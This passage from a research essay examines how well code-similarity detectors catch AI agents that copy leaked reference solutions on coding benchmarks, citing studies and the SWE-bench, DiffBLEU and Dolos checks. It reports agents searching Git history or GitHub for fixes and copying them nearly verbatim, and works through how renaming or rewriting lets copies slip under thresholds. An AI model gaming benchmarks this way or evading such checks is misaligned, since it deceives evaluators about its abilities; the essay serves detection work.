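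Other code matches for similar reasons. Two classes that implement the same interface need methods with the same names and parameters. Code generators produce nearly identical files for unrelated projects, and frameworks often come with boilerplate, standard code that every project needs. Normalisation makes such matches more common. Sajnani and colleagues blame it for the low precision of token-based detectors in general, and cite precision of only 60–72% for CCFinder, an earlier version of CCFinderX.

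Short tasks leave programmers little room to write different code. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) argues that there may be no reasonable similarity threshold for flagging plagiarism on such tasks, because even honest work can look suspicious.

The usual way to handle boilerplate is to exclude it from the comparison, as Moss and JPlag can do with starter code. An evaluator can also leave out generated files and ignore passages that occur in many independent solutions. But if the reference solution consists of a standard library call and an error check, this filtering removes the whole solution.

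Leaving out test code can also be sensible, because detectors miss many clones there. Van Bladel and Demeyer compared four detectors on the test code of three open-source projects. NiCad, which found nearly all the lightly edited clones in BigCloneBench, missed 83% of the clones in this code, while iClones missed 21%.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold that works well on one dataset can fail badly on another. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul used an embedding model to compare pairs of files in several datasets. One of these, OCD, contains ten short Java programs and nine modified versions of each. Automated tools made these versions by changing names, restructuring statements, and compiling and decompiling the code. The test had 450 pairs in which both files were versions of the same program and 450 pairs in which they came from different programs.

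The model classified every pair in OCD correctly with any threshold between 0.53 and 0.79. On BigCloneBench, the threshold with the highest F1 score was 0.17. When Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul used that threshold on OCD, the F1 score fell from 1.00 to 0.71.

Lowering a threshold can't make a detector miss a pair it caught before, so the model still finds all 450 copies and has no false negatives. The F1 score is then 900 / (900 + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. An F1 of 0.71 therefore means about 370 false positives.

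| Threshold | Modified copies missed | Unrelated pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 | 100% |
| 0.17 | 0 of 450 | about 370 of 450 | about 55% |

OCD originally had 4,500 unrelated pairs, ten times as many. If the model flagged the same share of them at the 0.17 threshold, its precision would be about 11%. Such a low threshold probably did best on BigCloneBench because of the dataset's mislabelling. Many of its supposed clones are unrelated, so a detector has to flag pairs with very little in common to find them.

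An evaluator should therefore set the threshold using solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, written by people or agents who had no access to a leaked copy. The evaluator scores each one against the reference solution and chooses a threshold that very few exceed. The evaluator then tests the threshold on a second group of independent solutions, since a threshold tends to look better on the data used to choose it. Even if none of 100 new solutions exceeds the threshold, the true false positive rate could be as high as 3%, because a detector with that rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of flagging none of them.

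The evaluator can estimate the false negative rate by making copies with known edits and counting how many score below the threshold. One threshold may not suit every task, because a long feature leaves more room for different solutions than a small bug fix.

### Which figures apply to agents

The near-perfect recall for exact copies, and for copies with a single changed name or value, should also hold for agents' code when a task requires at least one complete function, as in the AuraForge tasks, where agents rewrite a whole feature. But most of the evidence is from Java, and many benchmarks use Python. *A systematic literature review on source code similarity measurement and clone detection* found that more than 77% of the available tools supported Java, C or C++, and noted a lack of tools for other languages. The review's average precision of 86.3% and average recall of 88.4% across studies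 are of little use to an evaluator, because they combine different datasets and methods.

No figure in the main table applies to a two-line change like the Django fix, which is shorter than any clone in either test.

The precision figures don't apply to benchmark solutions, even for long functions. NiCad's 99% means that nearly all the pairs it reported were similar, whether or not anybody had copied. Those pairs also came from thousands of projects, where most functions do different jobs. The unrelated pairs in OCD were different programs too, which made them easy to tell apart. An evaluator compares solutions to the same task. These all do the same job and often have to call the same functions, so far more of the independently written ones will resemble the reference solution.

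## Can detection survive a semantic rewrite?

An agent that reads a leaked solution and then writes different code to do the same job produces a Type-4 clone. Comparing code is unlikely to catch these clones reliably. Every submission that passes the tests behaves like the reference solution on those tests, whether or not the agent copied anything. Checking for matching behaviour will therefore flag honest solutions along with the copies, while checking for matching text will leave most honest solutions alone but miss the rewrites.

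*HyClone* (2025), for example, detects code that behaves the same by asking a language model whether two pieces of code are clones and also running them. This is useful to a programmer looking for duplicated work. But if an evaluator ran it on submissions that had already passed the same tests, a match would mostly reflect that both had passed.

The argument leaves one way out, because a programmer makes many choices that neither the tests nor the task dictate. Let x be some feature of the reference solution that also appears in a submission. What matters is the ratio

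P(x | rewritten from a copy) / P(x | written independently for the same task)

If the tests require a feature, every passing solution has it, whether copied or written independently, so finding it is not evidence of copying. A detector can still work after a semantic rewrite only if it finds features that are much more likely to appear in a copied solution than in an independent one.

### Why undecidability is the smaller problem

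Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of programs, because it could then be used to decide whether any program A stops on any input n. It would only have to compare a program that returns 0 immediately with one that runs A on n and then returns 0, since the two are equivalent exactly when A stops on n. Deciding whether any program stops is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a proof along these lines. Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, reach the same conclusion from Rice's theorem, a more general result about what algorithms can decide about a program's behaviour.

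The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair, but many pairs can still be proved equivalent. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) gave language models 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each of several programming languages and used a program to check their proofs. The study's framework raised the share of accepted proofs from 53.0% to 79.5% for GLM-5.3 and from 40.5% to 73.5% for GPT-6-Luna.

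Even a checker that could decide whether any two programs are equivalent wouldn't let an evaluator tell copied solutions from honest ones, because it would also prove honest solutions equivalent to the reference.

### What Type-4 detectors detect

Benchmarks for Type-4 detection often count honest solutions as clones. In the OJClone dataset, for example, any two correct solutions to the same programming exercise count as a clone pair, as Kitsios and colleagues explain.

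Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested nine language models on such pairs. For each of 500 contest problems, they took two correct solutions and one incorrect one in C++, Java and Python, and asked whether pairs of them were equivalent. The best model, o4-mini, gave these answers:

| Pair | Same language | Different languages |
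|---|---|---|
| Two correct solutions, judged equivalent | 80–84% | 81–85% |
| One correct and one incorrect, judged different | 83–93% | 87–93% |

These are good results for the researchers' question. But if an evaluator used the same verdicts to detect leaks, the first row would be the false positive rate, and the model would wrongly flag about four out of five honest solutions.

Translation between languages hardly affected o4-mini, although *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) cites recent evidence that language models are less reliable across languages. Problem difficulty had a larger effect. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs that o4-mini judged equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs that it wrongly judged equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. When Sun and colleagues asked it about each of 900 pairs three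 times, its answers were inconsistent on 18% of them. Newer models do better on some of these pairs, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both failed on 24 of the 81 that o4-mini consistently got wrong.

Detectors trained specifically on clones have a different weakness. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 Type-4 detectors on code before and after small edits that preserve its behaviour. The 51 kinds of edit changed names and constants, individual statements, and conditions and loops. The researchers compiled and ran a large sample of the edited programs and found no change in behaviour.

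Before the edits, 25 combinations of trained detector and dataset had an F1 score above 90%. After Xu and colleagues applied all their edits to one program in each pair, 21 of the 25 lost at least 10 points. CodeBERT fell from 94% to 20% on a set of Java contest solutions. Some detectors still scored most clones above most non-clones, so a new threshold would have recovered part of the loss. For others, the scores no longer separated the two groups. None of the edits replaced a program's algorithm with a different one, so they would not turn version A of the interval function into version D.

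Detection also gets worse on new tasks. Kitsios and colleagues tested models on clones of functions that performed a different task from any in their training examples, which is the usual situation with a new benchmark. F1 fell by 31% on average for three trained models but only 3% for three general language models. However, the language models started with a lower F1, and neither group got much above 70%.

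Switching embedding models without changing the threshold can also replace false matches with missed clones. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) had a language model summarise functions from blockchain programs, then used several embedding models to compare the summaries, all with a similarity threshold of 0.8. One embedding model found 93% of the clones but also labelled every non-clone a clone. Another correctly rejected 84% of the non-clones but found only 31% of the clones.

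### JPlag's defences

Tests of plagiarism detectors usually have a better control group, because every student in a class works on the same assignment. Comparing programs that two students wrote independently shows how similar solutions can be without copying.

JPlag has two main defences against disguised copies. Token sequence normalisation removes useless statements and standardises the order of the rest, and subsequence match merging joins neighbouring matches. Sağlam and Schmid tested both on copies that programs or GPT-4 had altered. The table shows median similarity, in per cent, for an assignment in which 626 students programmed tic-tac-toe. The last three rows compare altered copies with their originals.

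| Pairs compared | JPlag alone | With normalisation | With merging | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated student programs | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Statements inserted | 5.3 | 99.5 | 22.4 | 99.5 |
| Code refactored | 13.9 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 39.0 | 38.1 |

Normalisation almost completely reverses the insertions but doesn't help with refactoring, which changes how the working statements are written. Merging makes fewer assumptions about the changes, so it helps in all three cases, but less. In C++, however, normalisation alone raised the median similarity of copies with inserted statements to only about 40%, while both defences together raised it to about 74%.

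Across six assignments, the two defences together raised the median similarity of unrelated programs by 0.9 to 6.8 points, which slightly increases the risk of false positives. Sağlam and Schmid consider the rise negligible, but an evaluator would still need to set the threshold with the defences switched on.

GPT-4's rewrites were easier to detect on average than the refactored copies, but their scores varied widely. In the tic-tac-toe assignment, JPlag alone scored a quarter of the rewrites below 11.3% and a quarter of the unrelated pairs above about 10%, so no single threshold could separate rewrites from unrelated pairs. GPT-4 is also an old model, and nothing guaranteed that its rewrites still worked, so some might have failed a benchmark's tests.

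Nocte, the graph-based program that reverses specific kinds of rewriting, had similar difficulties. Maisch and colleagues found that it separated the medians of refactored copies and unrelated programs by 76 to 92 points, but Nocte has rules for every kind of refactoring in that test. It made almost no practical difference on programs rewritten by GPT-4, which, like other language models, can combine changes that nobody has written a rule for.

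Sağlam and Schmid also had GPT-4 write programs from the assignment text alone. The median similarity between two such programs was 20–33%, depending on the assignment, compared with 0–6% for two human-written ones. If a model wrote or reworked the leaked copy, an honest submission from a similar model could therefore resemble it more than two human solutions typically resemble each other.

### Projects rewritten by agents

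Agents can now rewrite whole projects, and some people have treated low similarity scores as evidence that the rewrite is independent of the original. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, used an AI agent to rewrite it and released the new version under a more permissive licence. The library's original author objected, and the maintainer replied that JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one.

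In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had agents produce 69 rewrites of six open-source Python projects while able to see the original files. An agent then repaired each rewrite until it passed a set of behavioural tests or the attempt failed.

On one project, median JPlag similarity fell from 64% when the agents kept the original layout to 51% when they changed the programming style and 22% when they designed a new architecture. The researchers ran each combination of agent and instruction only once, so these differences are uncertain. They then repeated the new-architecture rewrite 54 times across all six projects. The median similarity was 12.6%, and 42 of the 54 rewrites scored below 25%. Of those 42, 34 also passed all the behavioural tests.

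JPlag found up to 10.5% similarity between rewrites of different projects, so unrelated code can score that high. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored no higher than that against their own originals. The 1.29% score for chardet is therefore to be expected from independent code, but an agent that had the old code open could also have produced a rewrite with that score.

The scores were also unstable. Three runs of the same agent on the same project, with the same instructions, produced similarities of 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between identical runs accounted for 61% of the variance, while the choice of agent accounted for almost none. An evaluator who tests a detector on only one rewrite of each solution will get a poor estimate of the detector's false negative rate.

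High similarity scores remain useful. If independent solutions rarely exceed 10% similarity to the reference, a submission that reaches 60% still needs an explanation. But a low score doesn't show that the agent worked independently.

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using rewrites of real repositories in the same language or another one. An agent first describes the original's behaviour and writes tests for it. An agent then rebuilds the project from the descriptions, without access to the original. The benchmark keeps only rewrites that pass the tests.

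The controls are independent projects in the same field as the original. A match counts as evidence only if the detector scores it as more similar to the original than every control. The table gives results for five of the detectors. The second column gives the probability that a pair with a shared source scores higher than an independent pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns give results for picking the original from 20 candidates.

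| Detector | Probability of correct order | Shared-source pairs caught | Independent pairs flagged | Original ranked first | Ranked first and above every control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of shared tokens | 0.29 | 3.2% | 12.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted token frequencies | 0.49 | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5% | 0% |
| Syntax trees | 0.56 | 12.4% | 12.8% | 5% | 1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.59 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 9% | 2% |
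| UniXcoder | 0.66 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 22% | 1% |

UniXcoder, which compares embeddings, did best at ranking. It put the original first in 22% of cases, compared with 5% expected from guessing. But it almost never scored the original above all the independent projects. If 20% of submissions were rewrites of this kind, and UniXcoder had the same error rates on them, rewrites would still make up 19.7% of the submissions it cleared.

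Translation makes detection harder, but it isn't the main reason for these results. When both versions were in Java, UniXcoder ranked a shared-source pair above an independent one 83% of the time but still caught only 9% of the shared-source pairs. GraphCodeBERT caught 50% of the shared-source Java pairs but also wrongly flagged 24.3% of the independent ones. At those rates, if one submission in five were a copy, only about a third of the submissions GraphCodeBERT flagged would be copies.

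These figures may be too pessimistic for benchmark runs. The agents in *Launder-Bench* rebuilt projects from descriptions, while an agent that has just read a leaked fix can also reproduce its details. Most documented copying by agents was nearly word for word.

### Traces that the task didn't require

Few rewrites change everything, which is the best reply to the argument from equal behaviour. An agent may carry over an odd constant, an unneeded branch, the order in which the original checks its inputs, or a bug. The task requires none of these, so an independent programmer would be unlikely to produce the same ones.

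The interval function contains a possible trace of this kind. Version A begins by returning an empty list if its input is empty, because it would otherwise crash when it tried to read the first interval. Version D doesn't need this check, since its loops do nothing when there are no intervals. If a submission used D's algorithm but began with A's check, the check might be left over from A. This would be weak evidence of copying, because many programmers check for empty input out of habit.

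Software birthmarks are an attempt to measure such traces systematically. A birthmark is a set of characteristics that a tool extracts from a program's code and compares with those of other programs. *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity* (2026) lists two properties a birthmark should have. Resilience means that a program and a version derived from it have similar birthmarks, and credibility means that independently written programs don't.

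Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, tested birthmarks on 352 Java files that three language models had rewritten. They compiled each file into bytecode, the simple instructions that Java actually runs, and recorded every run of k consecutive instructions that occurred in it. Several measures of overlap worked well. The best was the Dice index, which for two sets X and Y is

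2 × (number of runs in both) / (|X| + |Y|)

Runs of two or three instructions worked best. Single instructions occur in nearly all programs, and a rewrite easily breaks longer runs. A measure that depended on the order of the runs did very badly, which suggests that the models had rearranged a lot of code.

The researchers scored detection as the harmonic mean of the share of rewrites detected and the share of unrelated files cleared. With the worst-performing settings excluded, the score averaged 0.86 for rewrites by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and 0.93 for those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The Codex model's rewrites were the hardest to detect, and it also produced the fewest files that failed to compile.

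These results are encouraging about resilience but provide little evidence about credibility. The unrelated files came from different projects and did different jobs, so they were easy to recognize as not copied. Fedorov and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same files they used to report results, which inflates the scores.

The interval function shows why the choice of controls matters. When the same method is applied to its coarse tokens with k = 2, version A has 17 different runs, C has 15 and D has 19. A and C share eight runs, so their Dice index is 2 × 8/32, or 50%. A and D share seven, which gives 2 × 7/36, or 39%. The edited copy (C) scores only slightly higher than the different algorithm (D) because much of the overlap comes from ordinary features of a Python function with a loop.

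### Testing traces against the right controls

Moumoula and colleagues ran the test that the birthmark study lacked. For each original project, they collected a fingerprint of 97 to 172 facts, including imported libraries, distinctive strings and numbers, and configuration values. The agents' rewrites contained 48% of these facts on average, while unrelated projects contained 13%. This difference seems to be strong evidence that the rewrites kept traces of the originals.

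As controls, one of the researchers then wrote a new implementation of each project from a description of what it should do. Of a similar set of facts from the original, the controls contained 50% and the rewrites 45%. A rewrite had only a 40% chance of containing a larger share than a control, so the share of facts identified rewrites no better than guessing. The task evidently determined most of the facts. A face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same image libraries whoever writes it.

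US copyright law has a similar principle. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court compared two programs only after setting aside the parts that efficiency or outside constraints had dictated. This kind of filtering can remove much of the overlap between a rewrite and its original. *Launder-Bench* reports that, by one measure, about half of the vocabulary they shared came from the description of the required behaviour.

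The experiment leaves open whether traces are useful. There were only six controls, so the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 67%. The controls' author had also read the original projects and may have carried over some of the details the researchers were looking for, which would hide a real difference between rewrites and independent code. In one project, a tool for setting up private networks, the rewrites contained 49% of the facts and the control 18%. Part of this gap arose because the control left out some of the original's functions, but a gap remained when the researchers compared only the module that both had.

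A shared bug could be better evidence of copying than a shared library, since no task requires a bug. The tests must miss the bug, or the submission would have failed. Tests often leave some code unexecuted, where such a bug could remain. The behavioural tests that Moumoula and colleagues used ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the original projects.

An evaluator can look for shared errors by running the submission and the reference on unusual inputs. Given the invalid interval (5, 2), which ends before it starts, versions A, B and C of the interval function return it unchanged, while D returns an empty list. The match between A and C doesn't show copying, because any program that sorts and scans the intervals in the usual way would do the same. The evaluator would have to find an error that independent solutions with the same algorithm rarely make, and could estimate how rare it is from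 a collection of such solutions.

A whole feature, with its dozens of names, messages and default values, offers far more places for a trace than the two-line Django fix.

### When no trace remains

Version D contains no such evidence. It has none of A's distinctive names or unneeded branches, and it handles invalid intervals differently. The features it shares with A are either very common in Python or necessary for the task.

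Suppose one agent reads version A and then writes D, and another agent writes exactly the same D without having seen A. A detector that examines only the code must give the same result for both, because its input is the same. If it flags D, it is wrong about the second agent, and if it doesn't, it misses the first. A better model or a different threshold can't change this. In the experiments by Moumoula and colleagues, the session records showed that the agents had access to the originals, which neither JPlag nor the fingerprints could show.

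## How well does similarity to the reference work on agents' submissions?

Most of the copying that investigators have documented was verbatim or nearly so, and comparing submissions with the reference solution should catch at least that. Several evaluators have made such comparisons, and their results give a good idea of how closely agents' work normally resembles the reference. The results are much less informative about error rates, because none of these evaluators reports testing a check on submissions known to come from a leaked copy.

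### SWE-bench's exact-match script

In November 2025, a member of the SWE-bench team wrote a script to find out how often models' patches matched the reference solutions, and whether any entry on the benchmark's leaderboards looked suspicious. Patch files also contain bookkeeping such as line numbers, so comparing them as plain text would miss copies. The script therefore normalises them in three steps:

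1. It deletes any comment lines that a patch adds.
2. It ignores files that the reference solution doesn't edit.
3. It splits each patch into hunks, which are blocks of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them, and looks for every hunk of the reference solution in the submission.

A submission matches only if it contains all of those hunks with every line identical. It may also contain other changes, as long as they are in separate hunks.

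The table shows the results for the full benchmark and for two selections from it, Verified and Lite. It leaves out one outlier.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average match rate | Highest match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.7% (about 34 tasks) | 13% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 4% (12 tasks) | 11.2% |
| SWE-bench, full set | 2,294 | 2.45% (about 56 tasks) | 4.05% |

The outlier was an entry called Honeycomb, with match rates of 78.7% on Verified and 87.2% on Lite. Its match rate was also far higher than the share of tasks it had solved, even though a verbatim copy of the reference solution should pass. The file for Verified held 2,236 patches instead of 500. Only 16 of the 500 that counted (3.2%) matched the reference. The other 1,736 matched at an extremely high rate, most plausibly because somebody had included reference solutions by accident. The post doesn't separately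 explain the figure for Lite. The upload error showed that the script can find a large batch of unaltered reference solutions.

The SWE-bench team plans to ask for an explanation whenever an entry's match rate exceeds 20%, but an agent could copy many solutions without exceeding that limit. If an agent has the usual 34 matches on Verified and copies the reference solution word for word on 60 more tasks, its match rate is (34 + 60)/500 = 18.8%. If it couldn't have solved those tasks itself, the copying has raised its score by 12 percentage points. It would exceed the limit only with the 67th copy. On the full set, where normal match rates are lower, an agent could add 402 verbatim copies without exceeding 20%. A 5% limit there would still be above every normal entry's match rate and would allow only 58 copies.

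The script also misses any copy with a changed token. The later version of the Django username fix, for example, differs from the original only in its quotation marks:

```
reference:   +    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
submission:  +    regex = r"^[\w.@+-]+\Z"
```

An agent that pasted the line from a later release would therefore escape detection, although the two lines do the same thing. In a patch with several hunks, changing one token in one hunk removes the match for the whole task.

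The script is better at detecting large-scale copying. Cursor's auditor found near-verbatim copying in 57% of Claude Opus 4.8's transcripts on SWE-bench Pro. An agent that copied that often on Verified would have a match rate above 20% even if only about a third of its copies were still identical in every hunk. The highest normal rate was 13%, so copying on that scale was probably rare among the entries the team checked. This fits CAISI's low count for Verified.

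The average of 34 matches isn't a false positive count, because the team calculated it from ordinary leaderboard entries, not from agents known to have had no access to the solutions. Some of the matching patches may be obvious one-line fixes, but others may come from memory or from a leaked copy.

### DiffBLEU, a score that tolerates small changes

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to recognise patches that are nearly the same as the developers'. In one example, the agent Codex wrote a patch for a security flaw in the image library OpenEXR. Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it also worded the error message differently, added a comment and changed the limit of a loop elsewhere, so an exact-match test would not flag the patch.

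Their score, DiffBLEU, combines four measurements. If Δr is the developers' patch, Δc the submission, and Cr and Cc the relevant code around each, then

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δr, Δc) + 0.3 × BLEUw(Δr, Δc) + 0.2 × AST(Cr, Cc) + 0.2 × DF(Cr, Cc)

- BLEU, which researchers developed for scoring machine translations, measures how many of the submission's short runs of tokens also occur in the reference.
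- BLEUw does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords.
- AST is the share of the submission's syntax subtrees that also occur in the reference.
- DF is the share of the submission's data dependences that also occur in the reference.

For the first two measurements, the program removes comments, replaces literal values with placeholders, and keeps added and removed tokens apart, so that deleting a line can't match adding it. For the last two, it uses only code connected to the change by control flow or data flow, because otherwise the score would depend mostly on the unchanged part of the file.

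The score is 0.6b + 0.4c, where b is the average of the two BLEU terms and c is the average of the other two. A patch counts as a match if its score is above 0.75, so even if the surrounding structure matches perfectly (c = 1), b has to be above 0.58.

A short patch can fall below that threshold after very little editing. Standard BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four tokens. Suppose an agent copies a 20-token patch and renames one variable that occurs three times, well spaced out. The shares are 17/20, 13/19, 9/18 and 5/17, and their geometric mean is about 0.54. If BLEUw falls about as far, the total score is at most 0.73, so DiffBLEU misses the copy. In a patch of several hundred tokens, the same renaming would hardly affect the score.

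### What the validation of DiffBLEU tested

Shen and colleagues validated DiffBLEU on patches that the model Kimi K2.6 wrote for two random samples of 100 known flaws. Three security researchers judged by majority vote whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' patch, considering control flow, the use of variables and statements, and error handling. Shen and colleagues set the threshold on the first sample and tested it on the second. DiffBLEU separated similar from dissimilar patches better than exact matching and several other text and code measures. It had no false positives and a false omission rate of 1.1%.

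The false omission rate makes DiffBLEU look more sensitive than it may be, because most patches in the sample weren't similar to the reference. With 100 patches, a rate of 1.1% means that DiffBLEU cleared 87 to 95 patches and that one of those was similar. It flagged the other 5 to 13, all of which were similar, so it missed one of 6 to 14 similar patches, a false negative rate of 7% to 17%. DiffBLEU flagged none of the roughly 90 dissimilar patches, but with a sample that small, its true false positive rate could still be around 3%.

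A more serious limitation for leak detection is that the researchers judged whether patches were similar, not whether they were copied. By their standard, DiffBLEU would be right to flag a bounds check that Kimi had worked out independently. The validation shows that DiffBLEU is a good substitute for a person comparing two patches, but it doesn't measure how often DiffBLEU is wrong about copying.

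### DiffBLEU's results on SEC-bench

The researchers then applied DiffBLEU to 300 tasks from *SEC-bench* (2025) that ask for repairs to known security flaws in C and C++ programs. In *SEC-bench*, a patch passes if a memory-checking tool no longer reports the flaw when the program runs on a given input. The table gives the share of patches with a DiffBLEU score above 0.75.

| Model | On its own | As an agent |
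|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |

On its own, each model received the code that needed repair and wrote a patch without seeing the rest of the repository or testing the result. As an agent, it could read the whole repository, compile the program and run the crashing input.

The close matches are more informative here than they would be on many other benchmarks, because there are many ways to stop one input from crashing a program and the grading doesn't require the developers' way. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks, yet DiffBLEU flagged only 22.0% of its patches, so most passing patches looked quite different from the developers'.

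Shen and colleagues attribute the high scores to memorisation. On tasks they had altered to prevent it, the share of flagged patches fell to between 0% and 1.4%. But the agents might also have looked up some of the fixes during the run. The researchers disabled web search and browsing for their own benchmark, but don't say whether they did so for the SEC-bench runs.

SEC-bench does little to prevent retrieval. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that SEC-bench leaves the full Git history in place and has no controls on internet access. Disabling web tools isn't enough, because an agent with a command line can still download files. In one of the paper's tests, on the Go package bluemonday, an agent searched the Git history once, found an earlier commit that made the same kind of change, and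 followed it almost line for line.

Retrieval can't explain the 8.3–13.0% for models on their own, because they had no repository or tools. It could explain part of the rise to 22.0–27.7% for agents. Being able to test their patches may also have led agents to the developers' solution more often. DiffBLEU gives a patch the same score however it was produced.

### Average similarity on SWE Atlas

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised solutions in two kinds of task, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and writing tests. They compared each passing submission with the reference solution using two measures. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct added lines that occur in both patches divided by the number that occur in either, ignoring spaces at the ends of lines. The other measure, from Python's difflib library, is based on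 matching stretches in the raw text of the patches.

| Task and agent | Jaccard | difflib |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring, Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Refactoring, GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Writing tests, Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Writing tests, Opus 4.7 (mini-SWE-agent) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Writing tests, GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Writing tests, GPT-5.4 (mini-SWE-agent) | 0.08 | 0.14 |

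The researchers set no threshold. They reasoned that an agent reproducing the reference solutions would have many submissions with a similarity near 1, and concluded that the scores were inconsistent with verbatim memorisation. But they report averages, which can hide a group of exact copies. If 30% of the submissions were exact copies and the rest had a Jaccard similarity of 0.3, the average would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, the same as the average for Opus 4.6.

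The refactoring scores also represent more overlap than they seem to, because Jaccard similarity counts each shared line only once in the total. If two patches each add 100 distinct lines and share 68, their similarity is 68/(200 − 68), or about 0.51. So for patches of equal length, a score of 0.51 means that about two-thirds of each patch's added lines are shared, and a score of 0.35 means about half. Raghavendra and colleagues instead interpret the scores as meaning that the patches share a third to a half of their added lines.

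A copied solution can also score low, because the measure compares whole lines and renaming a variable changes every line that contains it. Version B of the interval function is a copy of version A with new names. They share only the lines `return []` and `else:`, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 2/26, or 0.08. That is as low as GPT-5.4's average for writing tests.

The difference in similarity between refactoring and test-writing tasks probably has little to do with copying. Refactoring moves existing code around, and 64% of the refactoring tasks specify the new code's interface. Someone writing tests, however, can choose the names, the test data and the order of the checks. A similarity of 0.5 is ordinary for refactoring but would be remarkable for a set of tests, so an evaluator needs a different threshold for each.

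The evaluators had removed the Git history, but the agents still had internet access. In 4 of 210 trials, an agent searched for content on the site that serves GitHub's raw files. The similarity comparison covered only passing submissions, so it excluded these four trials, which all failed.

### Dolos and public notebooks

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. Many contestants publish their code there as notebooks. The researchers used Dolos, a plagiarism detector, to compare each agent's code with the top 50 notebooks for the competition. They disqualified and reviewed any attempt with a similarity above 60%.

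The researchers found no plagiarism among the submissions that earned a medal. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the best agent earned a medal in only 16.9% of attempts. The researchers also acknowledged that it is hard to detect when an agent reuses a winning solution's general strategy. Dolos looked for shared runs of 23 tokens, so it would find no match between versions A and C of the interval function, whose longest shared run is 21 tokens.

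*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) repeated the check on 30 of the competitions and found another weakness. Dolos's default score is the number of distinct token runs the two files share, divided by the number that appear in either file, and notebooks are often much longer than an agent's code. If a notebook has more than 1.67 times as many distinct runs as the submission, the score can't exceed 60%, even if the agent copied every line of its submission from that notebook.

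They replaced the score with containment, the share of the smaller file's tokens that also occur in the other file. For a baseline, they compared 1,350 human solutions with each other. They flagged an agent's file only if both its containment and its longest matching run exceeded the 95th percentile for human pairs.

| Containment at percentile | Human and human | Agent and human |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.8% | 0.2% |
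| 90th | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| 95th | 14.3% | 1.3% |
| 99th | 45.3% | 2.0% |

None of the 924,750 pairs of agent and human files exceeded both limits. This is good evidence against extensive verbatim copying, and the method is an improvement because it sets a limit by comparison with other solutions. But human solutions on Kaggle aren't all independent. *TraceML* (2026) found that 23.7% of 4,465 notebooks had near-duplicate code in another notebook for the same competition, and suggests that shared starter templates are the reason. Human solutions that share code raise the limit, so an agent could copy a moderate amount without exceeding it.

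About 93% of the human pairs came from different competitions, so most of them had little reason to be similar. This also lowered the limit, which makes the absence of flags more convincing, but the same limit could produce false positives on a benchmark where every solution has to follow the same steps. Brilliantov and colleagues also compared embeddings for files from the same competition. At the 99th percentile, the agent's files were again less similar to human solutions than the human solutions were to each other.

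### False alerts on DoGBench

A similarity check can be reasonably accurate even if every alert it raises is a false positive. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked agents to update the documentation of open-source projects. A detector flagged patches that overlapped suspiciously with the documentation the maintainers eventually published. The researchers reviewed all the alerts they had kept and judged them all to be false positives.

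The agents had run without network access and with project names disguised, so there was probably very little copying to find. If there was none, any alert would have been false, even from a very good detector.

The same detector could have been very useful in an earlier pilot with web access, where 26 of 85 runs retrieved the original pull request and the published documentation. If all 26 agents had copied from these sources and the detector had caught half of them, it would have correctly flagged 13 runs. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would have wrongly flagged fewer than one of the other 59 runs on average, so its precision would have been about 96%.

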